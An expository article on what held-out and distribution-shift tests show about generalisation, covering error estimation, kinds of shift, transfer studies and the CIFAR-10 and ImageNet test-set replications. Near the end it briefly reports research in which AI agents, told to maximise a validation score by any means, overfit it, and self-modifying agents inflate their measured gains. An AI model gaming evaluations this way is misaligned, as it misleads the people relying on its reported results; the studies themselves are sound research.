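# What held-out and distribution-shift tests can and cannot show about generalisation

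## What a test of generalisation measures

Generalisation means performing well on cases the learner did not learn from. A child who has practised a few dozen sums and can then add two numbers she has never seen together has generalised. So has a spam filter that catches a message its makers never saw. In machine learning, where a program (a "model") learns a task from examples, researchers test the model on examples they kept back or on data from a changed source. In cognitive science, researchers teach people or animals one thing and then look for its effect on something else.

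*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of generalisation: the process of forming a general rule from examples, the product of that process (a concept, a rule or a trained model), and the use of that product on new data. A score on a held-out or distribution-shift test is direct evidence only about use on new data. Two models can follow quite different rules and get the same score, so conclusions about the rule, or how the learner acquired it, need further assumptions. Much of the argument over tests of generalisation is about whether those assumptions hold.

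### The held-out test

A perfect score on the training examples is little evidence that a model will do well on new ones. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that a program can label every training image correctly by storing the images and looking up the answers, but may have to guess at random when given a new image. Researchers therefore divide their examples into three sets. They train the model on the training set, use the validation set to compare versions of the model and tune its settings, and leave the test set unused until the end. A held-out test uses examples kept out of training, usually a random selection from the same collection.

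Statistical learning theory can guarantee in advance that many kinds of model will generalise, whatever the source of the data, provided the training set is large enough. For deep neural networks, the models behind most recent progress, this would take an impractical number of examples, perhaps trillions by the estimate in *Dive into Deep Learning*, yet in practice these networks often generalise well from thousands. Practitioners therefore mostly measure generalisation after training instead of proving it beforehand, and so rely heavily on the test set.

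What the test set stands for is a population: the full distribution of cases from which researchers take the test sample to come. For a program that reads handwriting, the population might be all the digits that a certain group of people would write. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of what test scores can support, define two quantities that are easy to confuse. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input, *y* for the right answer and ℓ for a rule that scores each prediction (in the simplest case, 0 for right and 1 for wrong). The empirical error is the average over the *n* items in the test set:

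$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The expected error is the average over the whole population *P*:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell\big(f(X),\, Y\big)\big]$$

A model that gets 100 of 1,000 test items wrong has an empirical error of 0.10. Nobody can observe its expected error, just as nobody can know a nation's average height without measuring everyone in it. The holdout method uses the empirical error to estimate the expected error.

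### Three conditions

Freiesleben and Zezulka list what must be true for the estimate to be a good one:

1. The model is independent of the test items.
2. The test items are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) draws from the population of interest, which means that each comes separately from one unchanging population.
3. There are enough test items.

Independence clearly fails when a model has trained on the test items. It can also fail through test-set reuse, where researchers choose or adjust models based on earlier scores on the same test set. The statistical advice, as Hardt recalls in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), was to lock test sets in a vault, but the field put them on the internet for everyone to download.

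To apply the i.i.d. condition, somebody has to decide which population is "of interest". The history of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shows how that choice affects what a score measures. Hardt and Recht (2021) describe it in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology originally took the training digits from two thousand Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high school students. A score on that test measured how well a model trained on the employees' digits could read the students'. The makers of MNIST shuffled the two sources together before splitting them again, so a score on MNIST measures how well a model reads more digits from the same mixture. The two scores support different claims, even though much the same handwriting went into both tests. Hardt and Recht say explicitly that the standard theory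 of generalisation covers only performance on more data from the same source.

A model can score very well on a held-out test and still fail in use if its data come from the wrong population. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had blood from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it collected its healthy samples from students on a university campus. The two groups differed in age, hormone levels, diet, exercise and alcohol consumption, any of which a classifier could have used to tell them apart. It would have separated the groups almost perfectly, and it would have passed a random held-out test too, since the held-out samples would have had the same flaw. The test would have measured performance on a population of sick older men and healthy young students, which is not the population doctors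 would use the blood test on.

No calculation on the test set can rule this out. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the i.i.d. assumption is not directly testable and works as a guide to collecting data. Whether it holds depends on where the items came from.

### How many items are enough

Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 test items right. How far might its accuracy on the whole population be from 90%?

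The usual answer rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws follows a bell curve around the true mean. For right-or-wrong items with accuracy *p*, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.9 percentage points, or roughly 88.1% to 91.9%. If researchers repeatedly drew new test sets and computed the interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

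This calculation treats 1,000 as near enough to infinity, and it plugs in the measured 90% as though it were the true value. Hoeffding's inequality needs neither step. In the form that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses for held-out data, the gap between empirical and expected error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With δ = 0.05 and *n* = 1,000 this comes to 0.043, so the interval is plus or minus 4.3 points, more than twice as wide. Part of the extra width comes from allowing for any accuracy. Chance variation is greatest for a model that is right half the time, and even the usual method gives about 3.1 points for such a model. The rest of the extra width is needed for the guarantee to hold at every sample size.

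On either method, precision grows only with the square root of the number of items, so halving the interval takes four times as many. To pin accuracy down to within one point in the worst case takes about 10,000 items by the usual method. That is the size of many popular test sets, as *Dive into Deep Learning* remarks, adding that thousands of papers a year make a big deal of improvements of a point or less. (Some of those small gains are firmer than they look, since two models that take the same test face the same hard items, and the difference between them varies less than either score.)

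Both intervals account only for random sampling error. If the blood-test startup had collected a million samples in the same way, its interval would have shrunk almost to nothing, but it would still have been an estimate of the wrong quantity.

### When the population changes

A distribution shift is a difference between the population a model trained on and the one where people test or use it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write it as

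$$P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X,Y)$$

where each *P* is the joint distribution of inputs and right answers. Their examples are ordinary ones, such as a recommendation system that learned from users in the United States and then serves other countries. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct answers on data from the training population, and out-of-distribution accuracy is the share on data from a different one.

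The inequality covers every possible change, so researchers sort shifts by what changes and what they assume stays the same. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. A model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs faces covariate shift when it is given cartoons, because a cartoon cat is still a cat but looks different from the photographs in the training set.

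In label shift, the frequency of each answer changes but its typical appearance does not. Diagnosis during an epidemic is the standard example, because a disease can become more common without changing its symptoms. Suppose that 80% of people with an infection have a fever, as do 10% of people without the infection. When one person in a hundred is infected, a patient with a fever has about a 7.5% chance of having the infection. When one person in five is infected, the chance is 67%. A model trained when the infection was rare will miss many cases in an epidemic, even though the fever rates it learned for infected and uninfected people are still correct.

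Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer. People in different parts of the United States use different names for the same soft drink, so a translation system's word for it can be correct in one region and wrong in another. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes hazy patches on chest X-rays that might have been labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

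Real shifts are often mixtures of these. No model, however good, can cope with every possible shift. Suppose that from tomorrow everyone calls cats "dogs" and dogs "cats". The pictures are the same as before, so nothing in them reveals the change, and every answer a good classifier gives is now wrong. *Dive into Deep Learning* uses this case to show that it is impossible to learn a robust classifier without some assumption about how the populations before and after the shift relate. Ilievski and colleagues point out that the established mathematical theories of generalisation apply to i.i.d. data, and that there is no general guarantee for other data. A good score under one shift is therefore evidence about that shift, and extending it to another requires an argument that the two are alike in the ways that matter.

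### Transfer, and why it takes two groups

Psychologists and educators mostly speak of transfer, meaning an effect of earlier learning on performance or learning in a different task or setting. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, give the example that learning to drive a car makes it quicker to learn to drive a truck. They admit that no absolute line separates transfer from ordinary learning, since any later occasion differs somehow from the first, if only in the time of day. The term is useful where success would surprise a sceptic. For example, a student who solves the problems at the end of a chapter has learned the chapter, but she may not be able to solve similar problems when the final exam mixes them with others.

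Near transfer is transfer to a task or setting much like the trained one, and far transfer is to one quite unlike it. A garage mechanic who repairs a new model of car with a familiar design of engine shows near transfer. A chess player who applied "take control of the center" to investment or politics would show far transfer. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give a laboratory example using the 2-back task, in which a person watches a sequence of items and reports whenever the current one matches the one two steps earlier. Going from 2-back training to a 3-back test is near transfer, and going to an IQ test is far transfer. These cases are easy to classify, but Perkins and Salomon warn that near and far are intuitive notions with no strict measure of distance, and Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, sort far transfer along nine dimensions.

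To detect transfer, a researcher needs to know how people would have done without the earlier training. *Transfer*, a National Academies review chapter on training for performance, describes the basic measure as a comparison of how quickly or accurately people master a task with and without first learning a related one. If newcomers need 40 attempts and people with the earlier training need 30, the saving is 25%. Transfer can also be negative, when the earlier learning interferes with the new task.

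Many experiments test both groups before and after the training period, which allows a simple estimate:

$$\text{transfer effect} = (\text{gain of the trained group}) - (\text{gain of the control group})$$

Subtracting the control group's gain matters because people tend to do better the second time they take a test, whatever happened in between. *Inhibition Plasticity in Older Adults* is a typical small experiment of this form. One group of 24 older adults practised over six sessions, another 24 served as controls, and the researchers looked for tasks on which the practice group improved from pretest to posttest and the control group did not. With groups that small, the result to look at is the size of the difference between the two gains, because one gain can be statistically significant and the other narrowly miss significance when the two are nearly equal.

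What the control group does also matters. A passive control group waits while the other group trains, whereas an active one spends the time on another demanding activity. Gobet and Sala argue that participants should expect this activity to help them, and that it should differ from the real training only in the ingredient under study. Otherwise the trained group may improve because of effort and high expectations rather than that ingredient.

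A held-out test measures a level of performance, and the uncertainty in its score comes from the choice of test items. A control-group experiment measures the difference that training caused, provided the two groups were alike to begin with, and its uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of people. An experiment with hundreds of participants and one transfer task can estimate the average effect on that task precisely and still leave open whether training would have any effect on another task. A held-out score may be based on thousands of items, but a score of 90% doesn't show how much the training contributed unless the score of an untrained or very simple model is also reported.

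### From a score to a claim

Psychologists who design intelligence tests and school exams have worried for decades about what a score entitles anyone to conclude, and Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow their answer for machine learning. On what they call the argument-based account, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score. A measurement *M* supports an inference *I* only together with assumptions *A*:

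$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

An assumption in this role is a validity assumption, meaning that it must be true for the conclusion to follow from the score. The three conditions of the holdout method are validity assumptions for a modest inference, from empirical error to expected error. More ambitious conclusions need more validity assumptions, as their scheme for benchmarks (public tests with shared data and a ranking of models) shows.

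| Inference | What must hold |
|---|---|
| From the score to the expected error (internal validity) | Independence, i.i.d. sampling, enough items |
| From one benchmark to other relevant ones (external validity) | Performance holds up across related problems, data and metrics |
| From benchmarks to a general task, such as image classification (content validity) | The problem, the data and the metric represent the task |
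| From the task to usefulness in an application (consequential validity) | The metric reflects real costs and benefits, and the task fits the application |
| From the best scores so far to the best possible (auxiliary validity) | The models are diverse enough, and the data include every relevant feature |

The procedure has four steps: state the intended inference, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against them, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts. GraphCast, a neural network, was the first machine learning model to beat the operational forecasting system HRES on several of the benchmark's key metrics. The question is whether an energy company should use it to plan its supply. The evidence on internal validity is good. Each day's weather depends on the previous day's,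 which breaks the i.i.d. assumption, but the benchmark's designers allow for this by splitting the data by date, and they change the test data every year. However, the metrics often penalise errors on rare, damaging events such as storms too lightly, and high-scoring models tend to hedge at longer range by producing smooth, blurry forecasts. The scores therefore support the claim that GraphCast's errors are smaller on average on the quantities tested, but do not by themselves justify relying on it in a storm.

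An obvious objection is that anyone can make an inference logically valid by adding the premise "if the score is high, the conclusion is true". Stating an inference this way is useful only when the assumptions are detailed enough to check, and some, like i.i.d. sampling, are hard to check even then. The rival correspondence account treats validity as a property of the test itself, such as a causal link from the ability to the score. That standard is more demanding, and perhaps better for a science of the mind, but it fits poorly with cases like MNIST, where the same score is sound evidence about one mixture of writers and poor evidence about a new group of writers.

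The argument-based account gives a way to compare the nine cases that follow, which range from photographs to brain training. For each case, we need to identify the claim someone wants to make about generalisation or transfer, the assumptions that connect the claim to the result, and the point beyond which the result no longer supports it.

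## Rebuilding the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

For most of the 2010s, researchers measured progress in machine vision mainly on two collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. Researchers compared their models on the same public test images, 10,000 for CIFAR-10 and 50,000 for ImageNet. They kept the changes that raised the score and started their next models from other people's best published models.

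Reusing a test set to choose between designs makes the models less independent of the test items, even if nobody trains on the test images. A design kept because it scored well on 10,000 particular images may have done so partly because of quirks in those images. By 2018, researchers feared that a decade of such selection had made the scores meaningless.

### How far reuse could inflate a score

Suppose first that researchers fix *k* models before anyone looks at the test set. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each model and adding up the chances of error gives a guarantee that covers all *k* together. With probability at least 1 − δ, every score is within

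$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true value. The number of models appears only inside a logarithm, so it matters little. With 10,000 test items and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is plus or minus 1.4 points for one model and 2.3 points for a thousand.

Now suppose that a researcher sees each score before deciding what to do next. Take a task with two possible answers and *k* models that answer by flipping a coin. Each model gets about half the test items right. The researcher keeps the answers of every model that scored above 50%, reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote on each item. Each set of answers is now slightly better than chance on these test items, and combining many of them by vote increases the accuracy further. With 1,000 models and 10,000 items, the vote scores about 60% on the test set but 50% on new items.

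The earlier formula fails here because it uses the number of models the researcher submitted, not the number she might have ended up with. She submitted about a thousand, but each score settled a choice between keeping and reversing, so after *k* submissions her final model is one of 2^*k* possible models. The logarithm of 2^*k* is proportional to *k*. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) state that the error can grow like √(log *k* / *n*) for models fixed in advance, and like √(*k* / *n*) for models chosen adaptively, using earlier scores. With *n* = 10,000 and *k* = 1,000, and ignoring constants, the error is about 2.6 percentage points for models fixed in advance and 32 for models chosen adaptively.

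### A holdout set that survives reuse

An analyst can overfit to a holdout set even while trying to be careful. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example has 10,000 random numerical features and a random label, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst looks for features that correlate with the label in the training set, and keeps only those whose correlation has the same sign in the holdout set and is large enough in both. She then combines the 500 strongest into a classifier, which scores over 63% on both sets. The holdout score is inflated because she used the holdout set to choose the features.

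Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set. She may study the training data as much as she likes, but to learn anything about the holdout data she has to submit a question, such as "what is this model's accuracy?" The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It computes the answer on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold (0.04 in the simulation), to which it has added a little random noise.
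3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training value. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the holdout value with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing anyone's record. With the noise added, changing any single holdout item would barely change the probability of each answer, so the answers can't reveal much about particular items. The number of questions the analyst can ask then grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of times she overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size.

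In the simulation, Thresholdout removed the false 63%. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the 10,000 numbers truly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. They ran Thresholdout with less noise and a lower threshold than their proof requires. Its answers can be off by as much as the threshold, here four points, which is more than many published improvements. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had no such protection, and anyone could compute an exact score as often as they liked.

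### Why so little overfitting appeared

The theory describes only the worst case. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied what usually happens, using data from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. While a Kaggle competition is running, entrants see their scores on one holdout set in a public ranking and can keep submitting. The final ranking comes from a second test set that the organisers use only once. Comparing the two rankings shows how far the entrants adapted to the public set. Across more than a hundred competitions, Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, says its authors were deeply surprised by how well the public ranking had predicted the final one.

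One explanation is that researchers act on only a few of the scores they see. In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far. The coin-flipping trick needs a score for every submission, and the Ladder publishes almost none. Blum and Hardt pointed out that researchers may follow the same rule unintentionally if they ignore everything except a convincing new record.

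Mania and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the models are too similar to count as a thousand separate chances of a lucky score. For each of the 2,145 pairs among 66 ImageNet models, they measured how often both models were right or both were wrong on the same image. If the models had made their mistakes independently, this would have happened on 62% of images on average, but it happened on 85%. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%. When two models agree this much, a test set that happens to give one an inflated score will inflate the other's too, so testing the second adds little to the chance of getting a high score by luck.

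Mania and colleagues also calculated how this similarity affects the guarantee. Suppose that the models are fixed in advance, that each is 75.6% accurate, and that we want all their scores on 50,000 images to be within one percentage point of the truth, with 95% confidence. The standard calculation allows about 257,000 models. Taking the observed similarity into account allows roughly four times as many. Making the stronger assumption that every model gets a core of easy images right and that the models err independently on the rest raises the number to about a hundred million. That assumption isn't exactly true of real models, but Mania and colleagues think the discrepancy probably makes the estimate too cautious. A very large allowance also helps when researchers choose models adaptively, because the calculation then has to cover every model they might have gone on to try.

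Limited use of scores and similarity between models could both be part of the explanation, but neither shows directly that the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet scores were sound. The obvious way to check was to collect new images.

### A second test set for CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, could rebuild the test set because CIFAR-10's creators had left good records and unused images. They had taken their pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million images organised under about 75,000 keywords, and had paid students to pick out clear examples of each class.

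The team first found the keyword behind every CIFAR-10 image by looking for its exact duplicate in Tiny Images. The keywords mattered because the most common one in the airplane class was "stealth_bomber", so a new set full of passenger jets would have been a different test. The team took the 25 most common keywords in each class, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. One team member then did the work of the student labellers, looking through the existing CIFAR-10 pictures for each keyword and choosing similar ones from the rest of Tiny Images, about 9,000 in all. A second did the work of the original researchers and removed any that were unclear or broke the labelling rules. The team drew about 2,000 of the remaining images at random, in the original proportions of keywords, and removed near-duplicates of anything already in CIFAR-10. They ran no classifier on the new images until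 the set was complete.

Then they tested 30 models, and every one did worse on the new test set. Most deep networks lost between 4 and 10 percentage points of accuracy. The widely used VGG and ResNet designs fell from around 93% to around 85%, and the best model fell from 97.1% to 93.0%, which more than doubled its error rate. Older and simpler methods lost up to 15 points.

The order of the models hardly changed, however. None moved more than four places out of 30. A straight line described the relation between old and new scores well:

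$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.62 \times \text{old accuracy} - 65.5$$

A model with 93% on the old test scores about 85% on the new one, and a model with 97% scores just under 92%. Each point gained on the old test therefore corresponds to about 1.6 points on the new one. Even some gains that looked negligible on the old test came with larger gains on the new one. Adding Cutout, a training technique that blanks out part of each training image, to one strong network raised its old score by only 0.12 points but its new score by about 1.5.

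Recht and colleagues tried several explanations for the drop:

- **Chance.** A sample of 2,000 images gives an interval of about plus or minus 1.2 points, far too narrow to account for a drop of eight.
- **Near-duplicates.** About 800 of the original test images closely resembled training images, and most models got nearly all of these right. That explains at most one point.
- **Tuning.** Retuning a VGG network specifically for the new images improved it only from 85.25% to 85.84%.
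- **Unfamiliar images.** Adding half of the new images to the training set and testing on the other half made almost no difference. This is weak evidence, since a thousand extra images are few beside the 50,000 already there.

They also reshuffled the original data, training models on the test images and four fifths of the training images, then testing them on the remaining fifth. A VGG design that scored 93.0% on the official test set scored between 93.5% and 94.0% across the five possible splits. I think this is stronger evidence on test-set reuse than the fitted line. If years of selection had fitted the design to the official test images, it should have done worse on other images from the same collection, but it did slightly better. Researchers also hold back parts of the training set while developing models, so the design could be partly fitted to those images too, but the check would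 probably still have revealed an inflation of eight points.

### A second test set for ImageNet

A year later the team repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). Like the makers of ImageNet, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr, choosing photographs uploaded around the same time as ImageNet's. They then hired workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and the name of a class, and selected the pictures that belonged to it. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. A clear picture of a throne might score 100%, while one with a throne half-hidden in the background would score much less.

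The team mixed pictures from the original test set into the grids to measure selection frequencies for old and new pictures together. They then chose 10,000 new pictures, ten per class, whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

The scores fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. When an answer counted as right if the correct class was among the model's first five guesses, the best model lost six points, or about five years of progress. A straight line again fitted the results well, with a slope of 1.11, and the ranking was almost the same. At the top, the first-placed model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new set, and a test of this size can't determine the order of models that close.

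The team also made two other versions of the test set from the same pool of Flickr pictures, with stricter rules for choosing them.

| Rule for choosing the new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every picture | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

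The original test set averaged 0.71. All the pictures had correct labels and came from the same source, yet the rule for choosing them changed the average score by about 14 points. That is as large as the whole range of scores among convolutional networks after AlexNet (the standard design for image recognition at the time). A statement such as "this model is 83% accurate on photographs of everyday objects" therefore means little without a description of how the photographs were chosen.

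### Where the lost points went

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Write *S* for the old test set and *D* for the population it came from, *S′* and *D′* for the new ones, and *A* for a model's accuracy on each. In terms of accuracy, the split is

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling gap}}$$

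The adaptivity gap is the inflation in accuracy that comes from reusing the old test set. The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the two populations that remains despite the team's efforts to avoid one. The sampling gap is the effect of chance in which images were drawn for the new test set, and with 10,000 images it is at most about one percentage point.

Nobody can observe *A* on either population, so the first two gaps can't be told apart for a single model. The team compared many models to argue that the distribution gap was the cause. Later models' gains over earlier ones were larger on the new test than on the old one. If reuse were the cause, those gains would have shrunk or vanished on the new test. Later models came out of more rounds of selection on the same test images, so their scores on the old test should have been more inflated.

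The argument has two weak points. First, as Recht and colleagues admit, reuse might have inflated every model's score on the old test by about the same amount, which would leave the order and the slope unchanged. Second, we would expect a harder test to produce a slope above 1 anyway. Their 2018 study contains a simple model of this. Suppose that one picture in ten on the old test is hard, one in four on the new test is hard, and every classifier makes six times as many errors on hard pictures as on easy ones. A classifier that gets 4% of easy pictures wrong then has an error rate of 6% on the old test and 9% on the new one. A classifier that gets 8% of easy pictures wrong has error rates of 12% and 18%. The order is the same, but the better classifier's lead grows from six points to nine. Some overfitting could therefore be present and reduce a slope that would otherwise have been steeper.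 To judge the effect of reuse, we would want to know the slope after allowing for difficulty.

Results on other tasks fit the team's interpretation. Mania and colleagues mention that Yadav and Bottou, who released a new test set for the handwritten digits of MNIST in 2019, saw no overfitting. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built new test sets for SQuAD, in which a system answers questions about Wikipedia passages. On new Wikipedia passages they found no evidence of adaptive overfitting, despite several years of heavy reuse of the original test set. On passages from Amazon product reviews, scores fell by an average of 17.4 points out of 100, so changing the population lowered scores far more than reusing the test set had.

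### The coins and the pictures

The models' accuracy still fell by about 12 points on the new ImageNet pictures, even though these matched the old ones on selection frequency, the best available measure of how easy a picture is. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the drop to a flaw in the matching.

They explain the problem with two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A is rigged to land heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. To find coins in pile B that match those in pile A, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the pile B coins that land heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will do this, so a large enough pile will probably contain some. The chosen coins have the same record as the rigged ones, so studying those ten flips can't reveal the mistake. But they are still fair, and will land heads about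 half the time if flipped again.

Selection frequencies are also noisy, because the team estimated each one from only about ten workers. If seven out of ten workers select a picture from Flickr and seven out of ten select one from ImageNet, the two have the same measured frequency, but the Flickr picture is probably harder to recognise. Many pictures in the Flickr pool are poor examples of their class, so the true frequency of a Flickr picture with seven votes is probably below 70%. The makers of ImageNet had already checked their pictures once, so the ImageNet picture's true frequency is more likely to be above 70%.

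Engstrom and colleagues tested this by showing both sets of pictures to new workers, 40 for each picture. The old test set averaged 85.2% and the new one 80.7%, whereas in the first measurement the new set had been slightly ahead, at 73% against 71%. Both averages were higher the second time, probably because the researchers hired only workers with a good record. The workers couldn't tell which test set a picture came from, so this shouldn't favour either. The researchers also repeated the matching on the original data with five workers per picture instead of ten. Using fewer workers adds noise, which should make the bias worse, and the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

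They then estimated how the models would have done on new pictures that matched the old ones. Reweighting the new pictures by the new measurements cut the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from forty workers are still noisy, so they also modelled the noise, which cut the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. So about eight of the 11.7 points came from the harder pictures, and 3.6 remain unexplained. The estimate depends on the statistical model they chose, though a second method with different assumptions gave a similar figure of 4.6. The remainder could include some adaptive overfitting, but also differences between workers or changes over the years in what people count as a good example.

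Correcting for difficulty also gives the slope that was missing from the earlier argument. It is 1.01 ± 0.09, so a one-point gain on the old ImageNet test corresponded to a gain of about one point on new pictures of equal difficulty. The claim that gains became larger on the new test therefore no longer holds for ImageNet, but the more important claim, that the gains were real, still holds.

I don't think the correction makes the absolute scores reliable. A difference of less than five points in how often people selected the pictures lowered the models' accuracy by about eight points, and nobody noticed the difference while building the test set. The correction doesn't apply directly to CIFAR-10, where the team matched pictures by keyword and by eye. Most of the drop there still has no detailed explanation.

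### Later evidence on reuse

The replications showed what effect remained after a whole field had reused the same test sets for years. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of reuse directly by tuning on the test set, which textbooks forbid. They note that the practice is common anyway. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular programming library, keeps whichever version of a model scores best on the same images used for its reported score.

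They trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three text tasks. In each run they trained one design with 30 random choices of settings, such as the learning rate (how large a step the model takes at each update). They then picked the version with the best validation score and the version with the best test score, and compared the two on the test set. On CIFAR-10, choosing on the test set raised the average score by 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the design. On the text tasks, which have much smaller test sets, it added 0.2 to 2.8 points. For most designs the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

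When only one design was tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 combinations of design and task changed rank, but only two did when all the designs were, and the winner didn't change on any task. The CIFAR-10 designs' scores were too far apart for tuning to reorder them, so the evidence about rankings comes from the other four tasks. The method was also a mild form of test-set reuse, since Fregonara and colleagues drew all 30 settings at random and never used one score to choose the next setting.

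AI agents that do machine learning research use each score to choose the next experiment, and they can run far more experiments than a person. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied such agents on eight datasets. One agent developed a model using a validation set. Another agent then received only a very short description of that model, typically no more than 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and had to rebuild it without seeing the validation set. The rebuilt model largely matched the original's performance. This is relevant to the counting argument about the coin-flippers because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible sequences of scores, so a model that can be rebuilt from a short description can't contain much information about the particular validation items.

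In another experiment, agents told only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far, as in a simplified Ladder, did as well as agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 validation items and 50 attempts, the guarantee is plus or minus 4.7 points at the seventh improvement, compared with 2.4 at the first. But the agents' good behaviour depended on their goal. When Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, the score was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to rebuild the models from short descriptions.

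Some ways of automating research overfit without any such instruction. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compares methods by which AI agents repeatedly modify themselves and keep the versions that score best on one evaluation set. Several of these methods showed large gaps between measured and true improvement. Simply keeping the best of several candidates inflated the score, but it produced about as much true improvement as a method built to prevent overfitting.

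CIFAR-10 and ImageNet leaderboards rank models by a single number, but many tests of language models now report separate scores for several tasks. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this weakens the protection the Ladder provides, because a submission can set a record under one weighting of the tasks even if it sets none under another. The test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions if the number of tasks is fixed, but with the square root of the number of submissions if the number of tasks also grows, even as slowly as that logarithm.

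To see whether this matters in practice, Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the voting trick. They submitted thousands of programs that each sent questions at random to one of two language models, then used the feedback to combine them into a final program. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the final program came first on the reused data, but not on held-out data, in 49% of trials on average. When it also revealed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the figure was 95%. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and they leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Still, the reassuring history of single-number leaderboards is weaker evidence about leaderboards that also reveal task scores. That history also has no bearing on contamination, where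 a model has seen the test items in training.

### Rankings and absolute scores

The replications support claims about how models rank much better than claims about how accurate they are. If one model clearly beat another on the old CIFAR-10 or ImageNet test, it almost always did so on new images collected in the same way. This inference assumes that reusing the old test has affected the models about equally, that the gap between them is larger than the sampling error, and that the new images differ from the old in ways that affect all the models alike. The replications support all three assumptions for the image classifiers of that decade. Concluding that a model with 83% accuracy on the old test will get 83% on new photographs requires the new photographs to be exactly as difficult as the old ones. A careful team tried to match the difficulty and missed by enough to lower the models' accuracy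 by about eight points.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested whether the order holds on very different images. They built a dataset about the same size as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it in other respects, then took the main network designs developed on ImageNet over the years and trained each from scratch on the new data. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and the improvements over earlier designs were similar in size to those on ImageNet.

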